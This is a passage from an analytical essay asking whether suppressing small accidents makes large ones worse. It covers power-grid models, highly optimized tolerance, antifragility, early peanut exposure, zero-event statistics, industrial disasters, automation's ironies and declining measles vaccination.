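The grid in Dobson's account drifts towards its limit because engineers strengthen it only after it fails. Po, Yeung and colleagues (2016) simulated the effect of engineers acting earlier in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality*. With repairs alone, a grid of 900 points settled into a critical state with blackouts of every size. When engineers also strengthened the most heavily loaded lines before they broke, the grid left that state and had fewer blackouts.

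Maintenance also needed less new capacity in total. It spreads spare capacity more evenly than repairs, which concentrate it on lines that have already failed. However, some versions required many more separate jobs. The least demanding version strengthened a few of the most heavily loaded lines at every step, but it stopped most failures only if engineers strengthened about three or more each time, which used much more capacity.

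Maintenance supplies the repairs that blackouts used to prompt, so suppressing blackouts no longer prevents those repairs. The simulation also suggests that engineers could use the average load on the lines to decide when to act. That load rose before large blackouts, whereas past blackouts gave little indication of when the next large one would come. A company can measure the load without having a blackout, but the simulation does not model whether it would spend money on lines that have not yet failed.

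Wang, Grebogi and Baptista (2016), in *Modelling, controlling, predicting blackouts*, tried better control of generators. They switched off the largest of ten generators in a simulated New England grid. The other nine could each raise their output by up to 80%, but they overloaded and shut down one after another, and the whole grid failed within three seconds. The researchers then made each generator respond more gently as it approached its limit. None of the nine shut down, even when each could raise its output by only 20%.

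In that test, the generators had used between 88% and nearly 100% of their reserves, which left little for a second failure. Wang and colleagues recognised this danger and designed a second system that shares the load between generators. But they also present the smaller reserve as a way to save money, and Dobson and colleagues would expect companies to use it that way. A company that installed the new control and kept its old reserve would be safer. If it cut its reserve to the new minimum, it might have fewer blackouts for years but be no better prepared for a shock that the control could not handle.

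Operators can also stop a cascade by deliberately causing a small blackout. In *load shedding*, they cut off some customers so that the remaining lines can carry the load. *Topological Analysis and Mitigation Strategies for Cascading Failures in Power Grid Networks* (2012) calls this a classical and quite reliable method. It is much easier to justify than leaving faults in place to cause blackouts at random, because operators need to cut people off only when a cascade threatens and can choose whom to spare.

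### Highly optimized tolerance

A system can have rare, very large failures without being near a critical point. Carlson and Doyle show in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* how careful design can produce such failures. According to their theory, called HOT, designing against expected shocks leaves a system exposed to rare or unforeseen ones.

In one thought experiment, a forester wants as many trees as possible to survive a fire. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and only gaps left as firebreaks can stop the fire from spreading. Each gap takes the place of a tree. If sparks usually land in one corner, the forester should divide that corner into small plots and leave large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. Most fires will then be small, but occasionally a spark will land in a large stand and burn all of it.

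With this design, more than 90% of the squares on a 32 by 32 grid still had a tree after an average fire. A forest with randomly placed trees can't keep nearly as many, because above a certain density nearly all of its trees connect and most sparks burn most of them. Fire sizes in the designed forest also follow a power law, although the distribution of sparks does not.

The two theories differ on what makes large events possible. In a critical forest, it is the density of trees rather than their arrangement, so moving a few trees changes little. In a HOT forest, the arrangement keeps fires small. One tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through, and if sparks begin to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. Manning, Carlson and Doyle call such systems "robust, yet fragile" in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource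 Regimes*. Carlson and Doyle's examples include computer networks that keep working after losing a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

A HOT forest is exposed to a rare fire from the day the forester finishes it. This exposure doesn't come from stored hazard or carelessness, so letting small fires burn would do nothing to prevent a large one. The forester would instead have to move some firebreaks to places where sparks are rare.

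### The arithmetic of a robust yet fragile design

Manning and colleagues describe a version of the theory that leaves out the geography. A designer has a fixed amount of protection to divide among several possible shocks. More protection against a shock reduces the loss it causes. The designer wants to minimize the total expected loss.

Take a common shock with a probability of 0.9 and a rare one with a probability of 0.1. Let the loss from each be 1 divided by the resources assigned to it, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and let there be one unit of resources in total. The designer has to minimize

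0.9/*r*₁ + 0.1/*r*₂, where *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 1.

At the best division, moving a tiny amount of resources from one shock to the other makes no difference to the total. A small increase in *r* reduces 1/*r* at a rate of 1/*r*², so the best division satisfies

0.9/*r*₁² = 0.1/*r*₂².

This means that (*r*₁/*r*₂)² = 9, so the common shock should get three times as much as the rare one, or 0.75 against 0.25.

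| | Equal split | Optimized design |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the common shock | 2 | 1.33 |
| Loss from the rare shock | 2 | 4 |
| Expected loss | 2 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss if both shocks become equally likely | 2 | 2.67 |

The optimized design reduces the expected loss by a fifth but doubles the loss from the rare shock. Choosing it is not a mistake if the probabilities are right and the designer cares only about the average loss. This is not backfire, because total harm has fallen even though large accidents are worse.

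The design becomes worse than an equal split if the probability of the rare shock rises above 25%. It can also be worse if the designer misjudged the odds from the start. Suppose the rare shock has a probability of 10%, but the designer thinks it is 1%. The designer then allocates only about 0.09 of the resources to that shock, which causes a loss of about 11 if it occurs. The true expected loss is about 2.09, which is higher than with an equal split.

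The same reasoning applies to any number of shocks. The designer should assign resources in proportion to the square root of each shock's probability, so a shock 100 times rarer than another does ten times as much damage. Manning and colleagues derive their power law from this relationship.

### Giving up some performance to avoid ruin

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) object that designing for the best average can lead to ruin even if every firebreak is perfect and every probability is correct. They compare this to gambling, where someone who always bets to maximize the average return will eventually lose everything, while someone who accepts a lower average return can avoid ruin.

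They changed the forester's goal so that each additional loss counts for more than the last, and in the stricter versions losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. They call the result *constrained optimization with limited deviations*, or COLD. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the original design saved an average of 90.4% of the forest. Two risk-averse designs saved 90.0% and 88.8%, but eliminated the possibility of losing the whole forest.

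The two-shock example gives a similar result. One simple way to count large losses more heavily is to minimize the expected *square* of the loss. The rare shock then gets about 0.32 of the resources instead of 0.25, and its loss falls from 4 to about 3.1. The expected loss rises only from 1.6 to 1.64. If both shocks become equally likely, this design has an expected loss of 2.28, compared with 2.67 for the original.

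Newman and colleagues think that COLD designs would also cope better with broken firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because their largest plots are smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also warn that avoiding ruin could mean giving up much more in other models. The forester gives up little because leaving the largest stands undivided gains him little, but a power company may gain a good deal more from running with small reserves.

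### Whether HOT explains real power laws

HOT has had some trouble explaining real data. Newman and colleagues calculated that in a two-dimensional HOT forest, fires at least 100 times larger should be 1,000 times rarer. In records of real fires, they are only about ten times rarer. Newman and colleagues also point out that the power law appears only if the designer is indifferent to risk. Most people are not, so their designs would have fewer enormous failures.

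Manning and colleagues reply that different versions of HOT predict different power laws. The version Newman and colleagues used applies when protection is plentiful and every plot is small. When protection is scarce, the theory predicts that fires 100 times larger should be ten times rarer, which agrees well with the records. They also report good agreement for power outages and web file sizes. This answers the objection about fires, but it makes the agreement less impressive, since a theory with several versions has more chances to fit the data.

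Simkin and Roychowdhury raise a different objection, that HOT produces a power law only because it assumes others. It assumes that the loss from a failure depends on its size through a power law, and that the resources needed to limit it to that size do too. These assumptions are less arbitrary for a forest, where simple geometry relates the length of a firebreak to the area it encloses. An equivalent for a power grid is harder to identify. Ódor and colleagues think HOT probably suits some failures that do not spread as cascades, which would exclude most large blackouts.

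Carlson and Doyle say their forest is not a realistic model of any particular system, and they regard the power law as the least important feature of a HOT design. Protecting a system against common shocks at the expense of rare ones makes the rare ones worse, whether or not the losses follow a power law. To show that a real system has this weakness, a critic would have to identify the shock its designers neglected and estimate its effects.

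## Antifragility and its critics

A design optimized for expected shocks can at best come through them undamaged. Nassim Taleb argues that some things gain from shocks, and that sheltering them makes them weaker. He named this property *antifragility* in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. In an essay published the same month, *Learning to Love Volatility* (Taleb, 2012), he urged people to learn to benefit from disorder, because nobody foresees the events that matter most. Suppressing small shocks harms an antifragile system even when there is no fuel or debt to build up, but it is hard to know which systems are antifragile.

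### The shape of the response

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, define fragility, robustness and antifragility by how something responds to more variable conditions. They choose a threshold for serious losses and measure how fast the expected loss beyond it grows as downside variation increases. Something is *fragile* if that loss grows quickly, *robust* if it hardly grows, and *antifragile* if more variation brings larger gains while serious losses stay limited. Antifragility is therefore more than the opposite of fragility, and measuring it takes at least two numbers, one for gains and one for losses.

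A coffee cup is fragile because harm to it accelerates as stress rises. It survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in a single fall that is thousands of times harder. Taleb and Douady argue that anything that has lasted a while must respond in roughly this way. If harm were proportional to the height of a fall, stepping down one millimetre about 9,000 times would injure a person as badly as jumping from thirty feet, and pacing around a living room would kill a person within hours.

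The mathematics behind this is *Jensen's inequality*. When a curve bends upward, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average input. Suppose a stress of size *x* does *x*² units of harm. A steady stress of 5 does 25 units of harm each time. A stress that alternates between 0 and 10 also averages 5, but it does 0 and then 100 units of harm, an average of 50. If *x*² is the gain rather than the harm, the same variation doubles the average gain.

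| Response to a stress of *x* | Steady stress of 5 | Alternating 0 and 10 | Effect of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of *x*² | 25 harm | 50 harm | Bad |
| Harm of 5*x* | 25 harm | 25 harm | None |
| Gain of *x*² | 25 gain | 50 gain | Good |
| Gain of 10*x* − *x*² | 25 gain | 0 gain | Bad |

The last row is an example of *hormesis*, in which something helpful in a small dose is harmful in a large one. A stress of 5 is better than none, and anything above 10 is worse than none. Variation wipes out the whole benefit here, so hormesis does not prove antifragility, though people often treat it as proof. Evidence that some stress is better than none does not show that irregular stress is better than steady stress.

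A *resilient* town rebuilds what it had after a flood, while a *robust* town keeps the water out. An *antifragile* town would end up better off, on average, than if its river had been steadier.

Financial options are the clearest example of antifragility. Suppose an investor pays $2 for an option, the right to buy a share for $100 next month. If the price stays at $100, she loses the $2. If the price is equally likely to be $90 or $110, the option is worth either nothing or $10, and she gains $3 on average. If the two prices are $80 and $120, she gains $8 on average. She can never lose more than $2, however much the price moves. But the investor herself has not become stronger, and her gains come from whoever sold her the option.

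Accelerating harm also explains part of Taleb's dislike of suppression. If a stress of size *x* does *x*² units of harm, ten stresses of 1 do 10 units in total, while a single stress of 10 does 100. Taleb told The Global Observatory, "I would rather have a lot of small problems than one large problem." Most people would agree, but the curve does not show that accepting ten small problems prevents the large one.

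### Taleb and Blyth on political calm

Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth applied the idea to governments in *The Black Swan of Cairo*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in 2011, a few months after protesters forced out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. *Suppressing Volatility and The Black Swan of Cairo* (VIX and More, 2012) summarises the article's argument that policymakers who try to smooth out volatility make the world more volatile.

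The first premise is that suppressing volatility hides risk. According to the notes in Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, Taleb and Blyth say that it tends to make complex systems extremely fragile with no visible risks. For example, a government that bans strikes and jails its critics can have quiet streets even though its people are as angry as before, or angrier. A passage that Prudent Investor Newsletters (2011) attributes to Taleb adds that the later the blowup comes, the more harm it does.

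The second is that small disturbances carry information. Mind and Market (2011) applies this to foreign intelligence agencies, which have little information to work with when a government has removed the ordinary variation from political life. The article concludes that states that tolerate small disturbances are safer, and closes by saying there is "no stability without volatility". Taleb's favourite examples are Switzerland, with its constant low-level tension, and Italy. In RealClearMarkets' *Taleb on Living With Black Swans* (2011), he contrasts Italy's mild turbulence with Saudi Arabia and Syria.

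The point about information is the easiest to accept. In *Is the Arab Spring a Black Swan?*, Falk (2011) reported a widespread view in Cairo that the more closely policy followed popular feeling, the more Egypt's position on Israel and the Palestinians would change. The new government had already opened the Rafah border crossing with Gaza. Outsiders who had judged Egyptian opinion by Mubarak's foreign policy would have misread it.

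The claim about hidden risk is harder to test because fragile and solid states can both look calm, so an observer needs some other sign to tell them apart. Syria fits the theory well, since decades of enforced quiet ended in a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. But the Saudi monarchy survived the Arab uprisings of 2011. East Germany's government policed its citizens about as closely as any in history for forty years, then fell in 1989 with almost no bloodshed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer suppression makes the collapse worse.

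Taleb and Blyth also chose their cases just after several Arab governments had fallen or nearly fallen. A fair test would start with every state that suppressed dissent and count how many later collapsed. Håvard Hegre and colleagues took roughly this approach in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), using data from 1816 to 1992. They found that full democracies and harsh autocracies both had fewer civil wars than the states in between. Autocracies were less durable than democracies, which supports Taleb and Blyth's argument, but a government that allowed a little more dissent was not necessarily safer. In 2008, James Vreeland weakened the finding about the states in between by showing that their middle scores on the usual measure of democracy were partly based on political violence. The pattern largely disappeared once he removed those parts of the measure.

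Wealth may explain much of the link between democracy and stability, because rich countries tend both to tolerate protest and to avoid civil war. Italy and Syria differ in many ways besides how often their governments change. The evidence is compatible with Taleb and Blyth's conclusion but does not establish that small disturbances keep a country safe, though governments have good reasons not to jail their critics even if doing so does not lead to revolution.

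### Early exposure to peanuts

The clearest evidence that sheltering something can weaken it comes from food allergies in children. Around 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold eggs until age two and peanuts until age three. *The Long Arc of Recommendations to Prevent Peanut and Egg Allergies* (Lin, 2026) reports that the share of American children with a self-reported peanut allergy rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. The rise alone does not prove that the advice was to blame, because parents may have become more likely to report allergies.

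A comparison between countries was more suggestive. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as in Israel, where parents feed babies peanut much earlier, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*. This prompted a British trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy). The researchers enrolled 640 infants aged four to eleven months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They randomly assigned each infant either to avoid peanut until the age of five or to eat the equivalent of about three teaspoons of peanut butter a week, in at least three servings. They excluded another 76 infants whose skin tests suggested that they were probably already allergic.

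By age five, 17.2% of the children meant to avoid peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those meant to eat it. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* calculates that the peanut diet prevented about one case of allergy for every seven children who followed it. *Prevention of Food Allergy* breaks the results down by the first skin test. Eating peanut cut the allergy rate from 13.7% to 1.9% among infants with no reaction to peanut on that test, and from 35.3% to 10.6% among those with a slight reaction.

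Children who had eaten peanut for five years kept their tolerance through a year without it. *Follow-up to Adolescence after Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (2024) covered about 80% of the original children at age twelve, after years of eating or avoiding peanut as they liked. By then, 15.4% of the avoidance group were allergic (38 of 246), compared with 4.4% of the group that had eaten peanut (11 of 251).

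Doctors in several countries then reversed their advice. In the United States, new guidelines in 2017 recommended giving babies peanut from four to six months of age. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used medical records to compare children before and after the change, and found that diagnosed peanut allergy by the age of three fell from 0.79% to 0.45%. But the researchers could not measure what the babies had eaten, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025). A commentary quoted by ConsultantLive adds that the records came from a limited set of practices, and describes the need for studies that confirm allergies by testing.

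Australian researchers measured both diets and allergies before and after guidelines changed there in 2016. The share of parents who gave their babies peanut in the first year rose from 28% to 88%, according to InSight+'s *Early peanut exposure embraced by Aussie parents*. The first allergy results were disappointing. Physician's Weekly reports that 2.6% of one-year-olds in 2018–19 were allergic to peanut, compared with 3.1% a decade earlier, a difference small enough to be chance.

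The difference was clearer when the children were older. Хусаинов (2026), in *Арахис и яйцо в первый год жизни*, describes a comparison that Peters and colleagues published in *Pediatrics* in November 2026. They recruited about 5,000 Melbourne infants before the guidelines changed and about 2,000 afterwards, and examined them at age six. About 6.5% of the first group had a food allergy, compared with 4.5% of the second, mostly because fewer were allergic to peanut and cashew. The University of Queensland's *Egg allergy rates declining in Australia* (2026) reports that egg allergy also fell by 17% after the guidelines. Many children outgrow egg allergy, and at six its rate did not clearly differ between the Melbourne groups.

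Comparisons between generations cannot rule out the effects of other changes, but these agree with a randomised trial, and evidence in public health is rarely stronger than that. The smaller effect in the general population is not surprising, because LEAP followed infants at unusually high risk and made sure they ate peanut regularly for years, while an Australian parent might offer a spoonful once and not continue.

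In this case, the old advice to avoid peanut acted as the suppression, and it seems to have backfired. It removed a benefit that nothing else supplied, and it prevented no harm in most infants. Most babies can eat peanut butter and feel fine, so the remedy did not depend on anyone having an accident.

The LEAP trial does not quite show antifragility in Taleb and Douady's sense. It compared regular doses of peanut with none, so it is evidence that exposure helps. Testing whether variation helps would require giving two groups the same total amount of peanut, one in steady portions and the other in irregular ones. There seems to be no good reason to run that trial. The children also ended up able to eat peanut safely, so "robust" describes them better than "antifragile".

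### What has to adapt

Eating peanut protects infants against peanut allergy because their immune systems change in response to it. In LEAP, children who ate peanut developed higher levels of certain antibodies to it, including IgG4, which doctors associate with tolerance. *Atopic Dermatitis and Food Allergy* explains that exposure to a food through the gut may reduce the risk of allergy, compared with exposure through inflamed skin. If so, the same protein that protects a baby who swallows it may help cause an allergy if it gets on skin with eczema. Eating peanut early did not improve the eczema itself.

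The claim that exposure strengthens is too broad even for the immune system. Taleb told The Global Observatory that people who work in a highly sterile environment are more likely to get sick because they are not used to coping with deviation. But Bloom (2026) reports in *COVID Lockdown Babies Still Have Surprisingly Low Food Allergy Rates* that children born during the lockdowns, who presumably met fewer germs than usual, had unusually low rates of food allergy up to the age of five. This shows that it is risky to reason from one kind of exposure to another. It doesn't refute Taleb, who was talking about illness in general, and lockdown changed much else in family life.

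A bridge has no mechanism that makes it stronger in response to stress. Each heavy lorry lengthens any crack in the steel a little, so a bridge that has survived a million crossings is weaker than a new one. People can inspect and repair the bridge, but then their work makes it stronger, and they can do that work without waiting for a lorry to damage it. A power grid or a bank is somewhere between a bridge and a system that strengthens itself, because its managers may learn from a failure but may also restart the equipment and carry on.

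Anyone extending the peanut result to another system should be able to explain what changes in that system after a small shock and why that change would help with a larger one. The system also needs time to recover between shocks, just as a muscle needs rest after exercise to grow stronger. A second flood does not strengthen a town that is still rebuilding from the first.

### Who gains when some are destroyed

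A group often improves because its weakest members disappear, without any member adapting. Taleb and Douady call natural selection "particularly antifragile" because a more volatile environment favours hardy species and eliminates those that depend heavily on particular conditions. Taleb similarly argues that diners eat well because bad restaurants keep closing. But the owners of those restaurants can lose their savings.

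Critics object that this argument hides who gets hurt. Taleb says openly that the strength of the whole can depend on the fragility of its parts, and he thinks society owes some gratitude to entrepreneurs who fail. That answer is reasonable for restaurants, whose owners chose the risk and can usually start again, but much worse when the parts are people who might die.

Selection can also make survivors appear to have grown stronger. Suppose an industry has 50 strong firms, each with a 10% chance of failing in a recession, and 50 weak ones, each with a 60% chance. A recession destroys 35 firms on average, leaving 45 strong and 20 weak. In an equally severe second recession, about 25% of the remaining firms fail instead of 35%. The rate falls because the first recession removed most of the weak firms, but an economist might conclude that the survivors had learned from hardship. If new weak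 firms replace the failed ones, the industry's failure rate rises again.

LEAP avoids this mistake because the researchers compared all the children they had assigned to each diet, including those who did not stick to it. Few claims that adversity strengthens companies or countries are based on a similar comparison.

### How much stress, and who decides beforehand

The benefit usually holds only within a range of doses. For example, the diet that protected other infants in LEAP might have caused a serious reaction in the 76 who were excluded. Taleb and Douady allow for such limits. They write that responses in nature are bounded at both ends, and their definition of antifragile excludes anything that gains from small shocks but suffers ruinous losses from large ones. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the term much harder to apply, because someone who has seen a system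 thrive on small shocks must also know what a large one would do before calling it antifragile.

This is also why critics complain that people apply the label after the event, calling a country antifragile if it prospers after a crisis and fragile if it collapses. Taleb and Douady offer a test that could be used beforehand and needs no estimate of how likely each shock is. It compares the result at the current level of stress with the average of the results when stress is raised and lowered by the same amount. Suppose flights at an airport are usually 10 minutes late. If 10% less traffic would cut the delay to 8 minutes and 10% more would raise it to 30, the average is 19 minutes, which is longer than the usual 10, so variation in traffic makes delays worse.

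The test is useful where people can measure the stress and its effects, as they can at an airport. It's much less useful for a government, because nobody knows what 10% more dissent would be. It can also miss a breaking point outside the range tested, which is where a large accident would happen.

Taleb's record is a partial defence against the charge of hindsight. In the RealClearMarkets interview, he recalls that his book *The Black Swan* (2007) discussed two examples of calm before a storm, Saudi Arabia and the "Great Moderation", a long spell of economic stability in rich countries. The 2008 financial crisis ended the Great Moderation, and research has since found that banking crises tend to follow unusually calm markets. But a warning without a date cannot be proved wrong, because even if Saudi Arabia stayed calm for another fifty years, the storm could still be said to lie ahead.

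Large shocks can also follow small ones that did not strengthen the system. Taleb and Douady mention close to 8,000 earthquakes a day below magnitude 2, or about 3 million a year. An earthquake of magnitude 6 releases roughly a million times as much energy as one of magnitude 2. A year of the small earthquakes therefore releases no more energy than about three of magnitude 6, and the world has more than a hundred of that size or larger every year. The small ones barely reduce the strain in the rock, and occasionally one turns out to be the start of a much larger earthquake.

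## What can no longer be learned when small accidents stop

Small earthquakes do little to prevent a large one, but seismologists use them to map hidden faults. Similarly, a small accident may provide useful evidence even if it leaves the hazard unchanged. Suppressing small accidents removes that evidence, and whether the loss is dangerous depends on how the accidents stopped.

Suppose workers in the factory with the failing pump used to slip on oil a dozen times a year, and this year the accident record shows no slips. The record would be the same if the manager had replaced the pump, if the pump still leaked but a new drain carried the oil away before anyone stepped in it, or if workers who slipped kept quiet because the manager had promised everyone a bonus for an injury-free year.

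Replacing the pump removes the cause of the puddle, so the factory loses a warning it no longer needs. If the factory installs a drain instead, the pump keeps failing and nobody sees the puddle that would have made them look at it. The bonus leads workers to hide their slips, which leaves the manager just as ignorant as the drain does. But the workers who slipped still know what happened and may talk if the manager stops penalising bad news, whereas with the drain there may be nobody who knows.

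### What a clean record shows

People tend to read too much into a record without accidents. Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation *n* times without a death. If each operation carries the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use 3/*n* as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when *n* is above 30. After 100 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 3%. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a surgeon would need 30,000 operations without a death,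 which is more than most surgeons perform in a career.

The limit is a poor estimate of the risk. Suppose engineers test ten safety devices together 100 times and none ever fails. If they take 3% as the risk for each device, they will calculate a chance of about 26% that at least one fails next time. But the whole set has also gone 100 tests without a failure, so its limit is 3% too. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for compounding pessimism in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with everything else the analyst knows, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can make later decisions worse. The rule also assumes a constant risk, so it is little help with a machine that is wearing out.

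Very low accident rates cause a similar problem. Suppose a plant expects 20 small accidents a year, and its manager treats 30 or more as an alarm. If the rate stayed the same, the manager would get a false alarm in only about 2% of years. If the rate doubled, the manager would notice within the year about 95% of the time.

A plant that averages 0.2 accidents a year would take a century to have 20, and by then it would have replaced most of its equipment and all of its staff. A single year's record is almost useless for detecting a change in the accident rate, because the plant would get through a year without an accident 82% of the time at its usual rate and 67% of the time if the rate had doubled.

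The safer plant is still a much better place to work. Even after its rate doubles, it has one small accident for every 50 at the other plant. Failing to notice the increase matters mainly if more small accidents mean a greater danger of a large one.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

The accident triangle, which encouraged safety managers to reduce major injuries by preventing minor ones, dates from 1931. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Nobody can check the ratio now, because the records behind it are lost. Heinrich was also describing 330 accidents of the same kind, such as falls on the same staircase, so his ratio gives no reason to expect that preventing cut fingers will also prevent explosions.

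Counting different kinds of accidents in one total can hide a growing danger. Suppose a chemical plant has 100 minor injuries and two leaks of flammable gas a year. Managers hand out gloves and fit handrails, which cuts injuries to 40, while neglected maintenance raises leaks to six. The total falls from 102 to 46, although the leaks, which could destroy the plant, have tripled.

Something like this seems to have happened at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack and exploded. This killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the board, said that BP had judged its safety by injuries to individuals from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's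 final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). BP could learn very little from these figures about *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment.

The focus on injuries also weakened outside pressure on the refinery. Oil & Gas Journal reports that federal safety inspectors concentrated on plants with high injury rates and had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

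The Texas City refinery had plenty of warnings. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the board's finding that 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years and that hazardous material had been released many times. *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019) reports the board's finding that the refinery did not encourage people to report bad news, so some warnings probably never reached senior managers. The refinery's problem was therefore concealment and inaction more than suppression. Slips had never provided evidence about the tower, so preventing them had not removed any.

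On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Company managers were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. A few hours before the blowout, the crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. Transocean, which owned the rig, later described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its injury figures.

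Managers could learn nothing about the well from seven years without an injury. Even seven years without a blowout would have been weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a rate of up to 3/7 blowouts a year, or about one every 28 months.

People remember these two cases because they ended in disaster, and plenty of refineries and rigs with low injury rates have never blown up. The cases show that a low injury rate does not rule out a serious process hazard, but not that it makes a disaster more likely. A proper test would compare many plants and count leaks separately from falls. Small leaks probably help predict large ones, because corroded pipes and faulty valves can cause both, so a manager who stops the small leaks without repairing the pipes and valves loses a useful warning.

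### Amalberti on the last small errors

The French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti argues that preventing small errors can become harmful once a system is very safe. A slide in his *Patient Safety, Present and Future* ranks activities by their risk of death, from Himalayan mountaineering at the dangerous end to scheduled flights, nuclear power and European railways at the safe end. These last three are near one in a million, beside a line marked "No system beyond this point".

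For professional fishing or mountaineering, Amalberti gives the conventional advice to reduce errors, because fewer errors mean fewer deaths. He thinks very safe systems are different because their rare disasters come from unusual combinations of events, each of which looks harmless by itself. Studying the remaining small errors therefore reveals little about the next disaster. Managers who still try to eliminate these errors add rules and automatic protections. They seldom remove any because, with so few accidents, nobody can tell which are unnecessary. As a result, the system becomes more complicated and less able to adapt.

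Amalberti also thinks people need to make some small errors to stay safe. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude and then corrects it gets a reminder of how easily he makes that mistake when tired. If the software silently rejects the wrong altitude, he gets no reminder, and may be overconfident when he makes a mistake the software does not detect.

The evidence for this is mostly observational. Pilots and other operators routinely make small mistakes and correct most of them, but that doesn't show that preventing the mistakes would cause more crashes. Amalberti's limit also looks less plausible in aviation now, because commercial flying has become safer since he began making the argument. He may still be right about the method, since airlines achieved part of the improvement by collecting and studying reports of small errors, which they never came close to eliminating.

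### Bainbridge on operators who are out of practice

An operator in a chemical plant might once have corrected a drifting temperature several times a shift. After a computer takes over the job, the operator has to step in only when the computer cannot correct the problem, so his first manual correction in months may come in the middle of an emergency. In her paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) points out that taking over requires both the manual skill to steady the process and the mental skill to work out what has gone wrong. Both skills depend on practice. In a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), she suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

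In this case the small upsets provided practice as well as information. Someone could learn from the computer's logs exactly how often the temperature drifts and still be unable to bring it back under control.

Air France Flight 447 is the usual example of the danger of pilots losing skill at flying by hand. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. A crew with more practice at flying by hand at high altitude might have saved it, but one crash cannot show how much skill pilots in general have lost.

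Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea beyond automation to other standard remedies for human error, including training and written procedures, which they think can also make a problem worse. That is a reason to check each remedy, but air travel became safer over a period in which computers did most of the flying. Passengers probably gained more from the errors that computers prevented than they lost from any decline in pilots' skill, and airlines can restore some of that skill with simulator drills.

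### Measles and the loss of corrective pressure

Vaccination may have removed some of the corrective pressure around measles, but not the warning signal, since doctors know at least as much about the disease as they did when it was common. Parents who saw measles every winter had an obvious reason to vaccinate their children, but most parents today have never seen a case. *Parental Vaccine Hesitancy, Trust in Physicians, and Future Vaccination Intentions* gives a common version of this argument, that successful vaccination has led to complacency because people without direct experience of a disease find it harder to recognise the threat. The pressure still matters because the virus still exists and nearly every baby will become susceptible to it, so each generation of parents has to vaccinate its own children.

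American vaccination rates have fallen, and measles has returned. The share of kindergartners with both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26 (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026). The country had 2,289 confirmed measles cases in 2025 and 6,943 in 2026 by 3 December, the highest annual total since 1991. About 97% of the cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown (Xinhua, *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026*, 2026). On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026), and Canada had lost its status a year earlier.

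The timing of the decline in measles vaccination fits poorly with the theory that the disease's rarity caused it. Measles had been rare in the United States for two decades by 2019–20, and about 95% of kindergartners still had both vaccine doses. If complacency were the main cause, coverage should have fallen earlier. Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) dates the decline from the COVID-19 pandemic and attributes the rise in exemptions since then entirely to religious and personal reasons.

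Surveys suggest that parents skip vaccines because they fear them and distrust the people who recommend them. KFF (2025), a health research organisation, and *The Washington Post* surveyed more than 2,700 American parents. One in six had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19. Most of these parents gave side effects and safety as their main reasons, and few mentioned difficulty getting to a doctor. Republicans were nearly three times as likely as Democrats to have skipped or delayed a vaccine, although measles is equally rare for both. Ninety percent of all the parents thought it important for children in their community to have the MMR vaccine, which does not suggest widespread indifference to measles.

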